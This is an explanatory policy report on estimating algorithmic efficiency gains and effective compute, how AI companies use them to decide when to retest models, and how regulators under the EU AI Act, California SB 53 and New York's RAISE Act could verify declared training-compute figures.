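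The estimate depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of about 4 times a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20 times. If k is low, extra compute seems to help little, so better methods account for more of the progress in the calculation. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 (no gain) and 50.

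The formula can also be used to compare models whose developers have not disclosed their training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability score of 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting, and its earlier GPT-4.5 has 2.09. With the average k, GPT-5's effective compute is about 28 times GPT-4.5's. The ratio is 16 with Llama 2's k and about 106 with Llama 3.1's. Epoch AI's analysts nevertheless believe that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Some of the difference in scores comes from GPT-5 reasoning at length before it answers, which takes compute every time someone uses the model.

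When researchers measure effective compute from performance in this way, the counting rule for the new model doesn't affect the result. The invented model in the previous section used 9 × 10²⁴, 1.2 × 10²⁵ or 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, depending on the rule. If it performs as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by the reference method, its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP under all three rules. Only the calculated efficiency gain differs, at 11, 8 or 2.4 times. But a developer that instead multiplies its declared compute by an average yearly efficiency gain gets a different effective compute under each rule.

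This also means that some apparent progress comes from leaving compute out of the count. Epoch AI notes that a distilled model seems remarkably efficient because researchers usually don't count its teacher's compute. Distillation helps a developer reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it helps much less with exceeding them, because somebody first has to train the teacher.

### Catching up with the leaders

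The highest estimates are of how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combined benchmark averages from the company Artificial Analysis with training-compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of 13 capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the minimum was falling. The median across the levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered more reliable was 57-fold.

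The lines for individual levels have very different slopes. The minimum compute fell by a factor of about two a year for one level and 30,000 a year for the next level down. The second estimate is based on only six models, released within seven months. Short gaps between models can produce absurd annual rates. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the same improvement happened every month, the annual gain would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

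A commenter on the post objected that the high figures came from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had arguably used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed both models, the figure of 57 fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and that newer models use more compute for each answer. Both trends exaggerate the fall in training compute. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

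Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the leading models' outputs and already know that the result is possible. A company deciding whether its best model needs new safety tests should therefore use the frontier rate. The catch-up rate is more relevant to a government that wants to know how soon small developers will be able to build what only a large company can build now. At a gain of 16 times a year, matching a 10²⁵ FLOP model from December 2023 would take only 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP three years later, instead of the 6 × 10²³ calculated earlier. That would cost about $1,700 at the chip rental price Heim and Koessler used. This seems implausibly cheap, which suggests that the 16-fold rate did not hold for all abilities over the whole three years.

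### The gain depends on scale and on the reference

All these estimates treat the gain as one number for models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small transformers and small LSTMs, the kind of language model that transformers replaced. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design.

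Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a gain of about 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP, but they compared transformers with a mixture of older designs.

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer, and the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Most other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by less than half. A small developer working with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20 from all of them together.

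These results are extrapolated to much larger training runs than those tested. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the trends may change at larger scales. The experiments also left out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the measured progress.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference model affects how fast effective compute seems to grow. Suppose a company trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using 4.1 times as much compute each year, the average growth for notable models. Their efficiency gain over ordinary transformers is constant at about two, so relative to those, effective compute grows 4.1 times a year, the same as physical compute. Their gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, so relative to LSTMs, effective compute grows 6.7 times a year. No company would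 choose an LSTM as its reference today, but one that kept the same reference model for many years could have a similar problem.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Errors in predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 benchmarks | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
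| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | About 2.1 | Depends on scale and reference |
| Epoch AI | The author's judgement of earlier studies, including post-training | About 10 | 2 to 50 |

Companies have published very little evidence of their own. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as guessing in 2025 that the gain was "maybe ~4x/year". The post describes this as close to two other published figures of about three. However, one comes from text prediction and the other from the falling price of using models, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

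Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, contained another figure, a threefold yearly gain from post-training improvements alone. Anthropic called this an informal estimate, and Epoch AI notes that the company gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying it by the usual threefold gain for pre-training gives nine, close to Epoch AI's guess of ten. But separate gains do not always multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the individual results.

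### When should a company test a model again?

AI companies began using effective compute in their safety policies to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy. Thorough tests take a lot of work, so a company would not want to repeat them after every small change. But if it counted only physical compute, it could miss a large improvement from better methods.

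Suppose three companies each repeat their full tests when a new model has a set multiple of the effective compute of the last model they tested. The multiple is two for the first company, four for the second and six for the third. Each company trains a new model one year after its last tested model, using 1.2 times as much physical compute. If methods become three times as efficient in that year, effective compute is 3.6 times as large, and only the first company has to repeat its tests. If methods become six times as efficient, effective compute is 7.2 times as large, and all three companies have to repeat their tests.

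Both rates are well within the uncertainty. The benchmark study's full range is a gain of 1 to 50, which would make effective compute between 1.2 and 60 times the predecessor's. At 1.2 times, none of the companies would have to test.

Such a rule also depends partly on the passage of time, because effective compute rises as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute quadruples in about 15 months even if the company adds no chips. At six times a year it takes about nine months, and at ten times about seven.

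A company can get a better estimate than the public averages by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing the compute they need, but it would still have to allow for the gain changing with scale. An improvement that cuts the compute needed by a factor of eight in small experiments might cut it by a factor of 30 in the final model. The company would then underestimate the gain and test too late. If it measured each improvement separately and multiplied the results, it might overestimate the gain, which is safer because it would test earlier than its policy required.

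The multiple in a safety policy is therefore a poor guide to how often a company will test. A company with a multiple of two and a low estimate of its efficiency gain could test less often than one with a multiple of four and a high estimate. To compare the two policies, an outsider would need to know each company's reference model, its measure of performance and the size of its experiments.

### What developers disclose about training runs

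Physical compute would be easier to compare, but most leading companies do not publish it either. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, found that developers of most well-known commercial models had not disclosed their training FLOP. They list outside estimates of 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 2, 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models gave only an upper limit for "most" of them.

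Developers that release their models' parameters tend to disclose more, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek did for V3. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on, and the usual formula for training compute uses both numbers. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that open-source models by definition have exact FLOP counts available. They themselves list Mistral, an open model from a French company, as having undisclosed training details.

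The same paper also confuses the size of a training run with the compute needed to run a trained model. It defines FLOPs as the total number of operations in training, but its example of progress is image classifiers whose "required FLOPs" fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion in less than a year. Those figures count the operations needed to process a single image. Training such a model takes roughly a billion times as many, since the developer runs more than a million images through it hundreds of times and adds the backward pass. The figures therefore show that models needed less compute to run, but not whether they needed less to train.

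Errors in estimates of physical compute carry over to effective compute. Suppose two equally good models appeared a year apart and the newer one used a quarter of the compute, a fourfold efficiency gain. The gain would seem to be only 1.3-fold if an analyst overestimated the newer model's compute by a factor of three, and 12-fold if the analyst underestimated it by the same factor. Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows for errors of that size. Scher used estimates with this label and less certain ones, corrected a few that he thought were wrong, and called the methods behind such estimates "shaky in general".

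Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, because nobody had a good estimate of its training compute. He thinks it plausible that o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the minimum compute for that level started lower and fell more slowly than his trend line shows.

EU regulators can get better information than the public. The AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources and time they used for training. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for reporting the amount of training compute and the method of measuring it. Developers must give the AI Office this information on request but do not have to publish it. The form has no field for effective compute.

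### Would effective compute work in law?

In principle, as methods improved, a limit on effective compute would continue to correspond to about the same level of capability, unlike a fixed limit in FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than training compute and expect it to need updating less often. They suggest that a standard version, based on an agreed set of benchmarks, could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now they recommend against using it in regulation.

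One reason is that effective compute depends on a model's performance, so a developer giving notice of a training run could only forecast it. The developer and regulator would also have to agree on whether to measure performance before or after fine-tuning, and on how to prompt the model.

Choosing a performance measure is harder. Loss is easy to measure, but like training compute it does not show which dangerous abilities a model has. Benchmarks are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can choose favourable ones or deliberately make a model do badly on them. A regulator with reliable benchmark scores could set a limit on the scores themselves, and would have little need to convert them into effective compute. The conversion only adds uncertainty. For GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, the same two scores gave a ratio anywhere from 16 to 106.

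A law would also have to specify a reference model. If that model were GPT-4, only OpenAI could measure it properly, and other developers would have to reveal details of their own methods to show how they compared. An open model would avoid this, but it would become less and less like the models developers were building.

These difficulties matter much less inside a company, which has its old models, its own data and staff to run experiments, and can correct a bad estimate at the next test. A legislature that wrote an average rate into a statute could be wrong by far more. After three years, a limit that allowed for a threefold gain each year would be eight times as high as one that allowed for a sixfold gain.

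Regulators can account for better training methods without asking developers to calculate effective compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect "algorithmic improvements", among other changes. The Commission could therefore use research on efficiency to choose a new limit, while developers keep counting ordinary FLOP. An error in the estimated efficiency gain would make the limit wrong for everyone, but it would not cause two developers with the same training run to declare different figures.

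## Can an outsider check a declared compute figure?

In practice, regulators still rely on what developers tell them about training compute. Ansari examined the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming a reported total. However, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts "verifiable after training" among the advantages of training compute, and the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon.

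An inspector checking a declared figure already has a model and a number to test, while one looking for an undeclared training run must first find the chips, the customer or an employee who knows about it.

| Evidence | Task | Who holds it | What it can show | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the chips and from the model | Declared figure | Developer | Mistakes and omissions | The developer's inputs are honest |
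| Logs of chip use | Declared figure | Developer or data-centre owner | GPU-hours, sometimes operations | The logs are genuine and cover every chip |
| Electricity records | Declared figure | Data-centre owner | Rough number of chip-hours | The inspector knows the chip type and what else ran there |
| Cloud bills | Declared figure | Cloud companies | The most a customer could have computed | All of the customer's cloud companies cooperate |
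| Customer identity checks | Undeclared run | Cloud companies | Who has access to enough chips | The companies can identify the real customer |
| Registers of large clusters | Undeclared run | Governments, chip sellers, researchers | Where a large run could take place | The register has few gaps |
| Test results | Both | Anyone who can use the model | Performance out of line with declared compute | The inspector knows how efficient current methods are |
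| Whistleblowers | Both | Employees | What the developer did, and why | Somebody who knows is willing to speak |

### What the 30% margin does to the threshold

The European Commission accepts a declared figure if the developer judges it accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". If a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total can therefore be anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

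A declared figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 1.3) and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁵ ÷ 0.7) is compatible with a true value on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. Two developers could train identical models with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP each and declare figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9, with both figures within the margin. The compute used for the largest training runs grows by that factor in about five months.

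The Commission allows the margin because developers may have to estimate the total before training ends. It expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but sets no narrower margin for those that have finished training and have complete records. The annex on training compute also has no rule on whether to compare the threshold with the estimate itself or with the top of its range. A cautious developer would use the top of the range and notify the Commission when its estimate reached 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one that used the estimate itself would wait until 10²⁵ FLOP.

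The margin also affects how much evidence an outsider needs. Suppose an inspector's own estimate is also accurate to within 30%. To show that a declared 9 × 10²⁴ is outside the margin, the inspector has to show that the true total is above 1.17 × 10²⁵. That requires an estimate of at least 1.67 × 10²⁵, again almost 1.9 times the declared figure. If the gap is smaller, both sides may have calculated correctly.

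### Checking the developer's records

The easiest check is to compare the compute estimate based on the chips with the one based on the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. But the two estimates for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which seems to be the Commission's Model H, differ by a factor of 9.9, and nobody has accused Meta of hiding anything. A regulator would do better to ask about any difference above a factor of two and to treat even a tenfold difference as a reason to investigate rather than proof of non-compliance.

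This check detects mistakes well but fraud badly, because the developer supplies the chip count, hours, parameters and tokens, and can therefore make two false estimates agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say that for direct verification the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Electricity use provides a partly independent check on a declared figure. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours. If each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the run uses about 9 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who found 9 gigawatt-hours in the data centre's records could calculate the chip-hours but would have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵. The inspector could therefore detect that a developer had left out most of a run, but could not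 tell which side of the threshold a borderline model fell on. The inspector would also have to know what else the site was doing. Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

With records from the chips, the inspector would not have to guess utilisation. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and software on the machine can reach them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to change the result. A count of operations would also include work that the Commission leaves out, such as recomputed activations, so the inspector would still need the developer's help to get from the count to the declared figure.

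### What a cloud company can confirm

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company holds records of their use and has less reason than the developer to lie about them. Cloud companies already record chip type, hours, network layout and power use for billing and maintenance. Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring today.

Cloud bills give an upper limit on training compute, so they can show that a small customer stayed below a threshold much more easily than they can show that a large one crossed it. Suppose a customer rented 500 H100s for 100 days. Even at their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no training run on them reached the EU threshold. With 20,000 chips over the same period, the total at 40% utilisation would be about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A declared figure of 9 × 10²⁴ could still be correct, because the customer may have used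 the rest for experiments, other models or answering its users.

Cloud companies could narrow this down by classifying the work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in tests where nobody tried to mislead them. That accuracy still produces many false alarms when large training runs are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier mislabelled 5% of each kind of job, it would find 19 of the training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested how well it would detect training that a customer had disguised.

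Two other conditions are often not met. The cloud company has to be independent of the developer, but some developers belong to the same corporate group as their cloud company or work closely with it. The regulator also has to obtain the records, but Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records from their cloud company and submit them as proof. This would suit developers with nothing to hide, and a refusal might be informative.

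### Looking for runs that nobody declared

Cloud companies could also help find undeclared runs by checking who their largest customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They would record a customer's owners, corporate structure and purpose. The running total of chip-hours that Egan and Heim proposed could trigger a warning at a set fraction of the threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a warning at the halfway point would come at about 3.5 million H100-hours, assuming 40% utilisation. The cloud company would not need to see the customer's code or data.

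Ansari rates customer checks as feasible in the near term, although cloud companies would have to combine their records to notice a customer that split its work across several companies. A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud company to report it.

For those companies, a regulator could keep a register of large clusters. Some of the information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues suggest adding reports from owners and chip sellers, with satellite images and other surveillance as a last resort.

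The best public attempt at such a register has large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. A government with the power to demand documents could probably do much better.

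Analysts identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this works reliably for facilities above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail for smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, one month to reach the EU's 10²⁵, and three days to reach the 10²⁴ limit in the strictest treaty proposal. With 1,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁴ would take a month. Satellite images are therefore reasonably well suited to checking the present state thresholds and less so to checking the EU's, and they would miss many sites that could exceed the treaty limit. Even a complete register of data centres would only show where a training run could have taken place.

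A regulator can also look more closely at any finished model that does much better in tests than its declared compute would predict. Erben and colleagues suggest such spot checks for models that developers say are well below the threshold.

Better methods and hidden compute both improve a model's performance, so an outsider cannot easily tell them apart from its results. Suppose a new model performs like one that used 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Estimates from text prediction put yearly efficiency gains at 1.8 to 6.3 times, so the new model would have needed between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A declared total of 5 × 10²⁴ would look suspicious. But estimates from benchmark scores allow a gain of up to 50 times, which would lower the minimum to 2 × 10²⁴, below the declared total. Distillation weakens the test further, since the Commission does not count the teacher's training. An unusually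 good result is therefore reason enough to request documents but poor grounds for a fine.

Employees can supply evidence that none of these records contain. An engineer may know that a developer split one project into two to stay below a threshold, or that a manager ordered a training stage left out of the total. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, and Erben and colleagues would make these available to employees of both developers and cloud companies. Such reports depend on someone understanding the whole calculation, including the counting rule, and perhaps very few people in a large company do.

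### Shavit's chip logs and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for verifying training runs without trusting the developer. During training, a chip's memory holds part of the model. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy that part and calculate a hash, a short code derived from the copy. The developer would keep the copy, and the inspector would get only the hash, which reveals nothing about the model but would not match a different copy.

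The developer also keeps a training transcript for each model, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript that leads to it. The data and settings almost exactly determine the final parameters, so it should be very hard to invent a false transcript that produces the same parameters. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would check the transcript by repeating parts of the training on a cluster they both trust and comparing the results.

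An inspector does not need to examine every chip. For a run that lasts a year, the number of randomly chosen chips to inspect during that year is

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run and q is the chance that any one inspected chip contains evidence of it. Shavit gives an example close to the EU threshold, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s. If the chips worked at full speed, the run would occupy only 314 of them for a year, or 0.31%. With a copy every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month, so q is about 0.3%. A 90% chance of catching the run therefore requires 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month.

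A lower threshold requires more inspections. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the same formula requires inspecting about 76,000 of 100,000 chips. Shavit's method would therefore be practical for the EU's systemic-risk threshold but hardly practical for its lower threshold for general-purpose models.

Shavit's calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy made before a run passes the limit does not show that the run will pass it. To cover smaller violations, inspectors could halve the limit in the calculation and inspect twice as many chips, but they would then also collect evidence about many legal runs.

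Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, the world now has twice as many chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, but the organisation would still be small compared with the industry it would oversee.

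The obstacles are mostly technical. Shavit describes the plan as a high-level design with open problems and says it is not "shovel-ready". Nobody has yet produced an efficient and provably secure way to check transcripts, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The chips used to train AI also run climate models and other scientific programs, and their built-in software cannot easily detect when to record. Until somebody solves this, owners would have to exempt some chips, and inspectors could draw conclusions only about the rest.

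### How mature are the other methods?

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones that work today mostly use records or people: cloud bills, coarse electricity monitoring and data-centre inspections. Chip registers are feasible in the near term, as are location checks that time how quickly a chip answers a message. Ansari's sources expect the location checks to cost less than $1 million over several years. These methods can show how many chips a company has and where they are, but reveal little about what the chips have been calculating.

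Mechanisms for measuring a training run still need research. Chip makers would take between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would then take another four years to become common enough to matter. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared, the counters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Chips can already produce a signed statement about a program they ran in a protected area, but each statement covers only one chip, and large training runs use thousands.

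Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most urgently are the least ready. The ratings rely on published work, so they may understate how far a chip maker has progressed. Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs companies more than compliance and any cheating by states leaves traces that an inspector can find.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include faster development of verification technology among seven areas for American policy. The aim is to let governments that distrust each other still make agreements about AI.

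Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification of such agreements into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as compute limits get lower, for the reasons that apply to satellites. They think present technology can solve the other two, partly because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and partly because inspectors could have a facility switched off if they could not tell what it was doing.

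Switching off a data centre may enforce a ban, but under a rule that allows training up to a limit, inspectors would still have to establish how much compute was used. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and three would have inspectors rerun declared work to check whether it gave the declared result.

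### Publishing how a company divides its computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish the share of their computing power that went to each activity, perhaps every two weeks, instead of a total for each model. The aim is to let companies show that they have slowed down AI research by moving chips to other work, such as serving customers.

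The company would first log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the person or program responsible, and the data or model involved. It would then label each job as research that improves AI capabilities, other research, service to customers, or monitoring for misuse, and estimate how much of its hardware stood idle. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% goes to serving customers in ways that produce results the company later uses for training. An outside auditor would check the report.

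Companies use several types of chip, so their GPU-hours need weights before anyone can add them up. Dean and Larsen suggest a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 Nvidia B200s and serves customers on 50,000 older A100s, all running the whole time. Research is 50% of the total in plain GPU-hours. If the weights are based on dense 16-bit speed, a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s and an A100 as 0.32, and the research share rises to 88%. With weights based on memory bandwidth (2.4 and 0.6), it is 80%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, so readers could at least see which weights were used.

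They don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to distort the figures. They claim that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real company, and in the example above, the choice of weights alone causes an error of 8 percentage points.

An error of 6% may be acceptable for showing that research fell from two thirds of a company's computing power to a fifth, but it would be far too large for checking whether a training run crossed a compute threshold. If the 6% refers to all the computing power of a company with a million H100-equivalents, the uncertainty amounts to 60,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single two-week reporting period, nearly three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

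The audit would include publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had labelled as something other than capabilities research. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If the company had mislabelled 5% of the computing power in this category, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79% of the time. Somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

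### Which hours were training?

Better logs would show how much computation took place, but the legal total would still depend on which operations the rule counts. Even if an auditor with perfect records confirmed every operation behind the hypothetical model and teacher described earlier, the model would be above the EU's systemic-risk threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under the rule in Erben and colleagues' study.

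The Commission's total depends partly on facts unrelated to chips, such as whether the developer published its synthetic text, whether it discarded a failed batch, and whether an experiment helped only through what people learned from it. An auditor would need publication records, file histories and interviews to check these points, and the question about the experiment may have no clear answer.

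Shavit's transcripts would help an inspector most, because they show the data, the settings and the share of reinforcement learning, so the inspector could apply several counting rules to the same run. But a transcript starts when training starts, so it includes the synthetic text the model learned from but not how many operations another model performed to write it, perhaps months earlier in a different data centre. Inspectors would need a second set of records for that work and a reliable link between the two. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for this kind of link, which marks whether a model's answers were later used in training.

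The same problem affects simpler promises. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such rules are verifiable, and gives the example of a claim that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones. An inspector might be able to confirm this from the chips' activity. But generating answers can take most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and a chip that only generates answers looks like one that serves customers. If the developer generated the answers in one building and updated the model in another, the first building could pass the inspection even though nearly all of its computation counted as training.

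## What does a compute threshold need in order to be enforceable in law?

Even if everyone agrees which operations count as training, a court needs to know how much error is allowed in a declared compute total and who has the burden of proof. Speed limits are enforceable partly because the law answers both questions. Police measure speed with an approved device and usually allow a small margin for error, and a driver who disputes the reading has to produce evidence.

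A law that sets a training-compute threshold needs a unit, a counting rule, a method of calculation, an error margin, a record that developers must keep, a rule about who must prove the figure, and a way to change the threshold.

| Element | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations | Operations |
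| Counting rule | A recital and non-binding guidelines | One sentence in the statute | None in the June 2025 bill, except for distilled models |
| Method | Any that the developer judges accurate enough | None given | None given |
| Error margin | 30%, in the guidelines | None | None |
| Record | The estimate, the method and the assumptions | None specifically for compute | None specifically for compute |
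| Who proves the figure | The Commission, if it alleges a breach; the developer, if it disputes the consequences | The state | The state |
| Changing the threshold | The Commission | The legislature, after an official review | The legislature |

All three laws set their thresholds as an amount of computation, but commentators still mistake this for a rate. CSIS's comparison of frontier AI laws, for example, explains FLOPs as operations per second.

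California's rule for counting compute is short but binding, because it is in the statute. The EU's rule is much more detailed, but most of it is in guidelines that the European Commission says do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines do restrict the Commission, because EU courts generally expect an authority to follow its own published guidelines unless it can justify an exception. A developer that was fined despite following them would therefore have a strong defence.

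The lack of an error margin in the American laws matters for models near the threshold. If a Californian developer estimates its total at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and knows that the estimate could be 20% too low, the law gives it no rule for deciding whether to treat the model as covered.

### Who has to prove the figure?

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless somebody shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

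The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If they know one to three weeks ahead, as Erben and colleagues think is typical, the deadline falls between a week before training starts and a week after.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to control. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the Commission informs the developer, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

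The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it gets easier for a developer to argue that its model lacks them as the leading models improve. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored far below the leaders in late 2026 would have a reasonable case. Allowing developers to rebut the presumption therefore has some of the effect of a higher threshold, but each developer has to apply separately and comply in the meantime.

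The presumption helps the Commission only once it knows the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sends no notification, the Commission would have to prove a breach before fining the developer, as it does in competition cases. The 30% margin makes a breach harder to prove because it depends on the developer's "best judgement", so the Commission might have to show that the judgement was unreasonable as well as wrong.

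Suppose the developer in the earlier example counted 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it left out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which brings the Commission's total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer could argue that the article setting the threshold mentions only computation used for "training", and that synthetic data appears in a recital, which can help interpret a law but cannot create a duty. It could also argue that the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and that the developer took its counting rule from a study published by the Commission's own research centre. The Commission would reply that the recital names synthetic data and that the guidelines gave developers clear notice. The Commission would probably win on the total, but a court might well reduce the fine.

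The Commission can avoid this argument by itself designating a model as a systemic risk, with or without an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles and recitals, include the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The duties then start when the Commission informs the developer, so the developer is not penalised for failing to notify the Commission earlier. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

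In California, developers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the attorney general has to sue if they get it wrong. The state would then have to prove the total compute used from the developer's own records. SB 1047 would have given the state a second source of evidence by placing duties on companies that supply computing power, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers.

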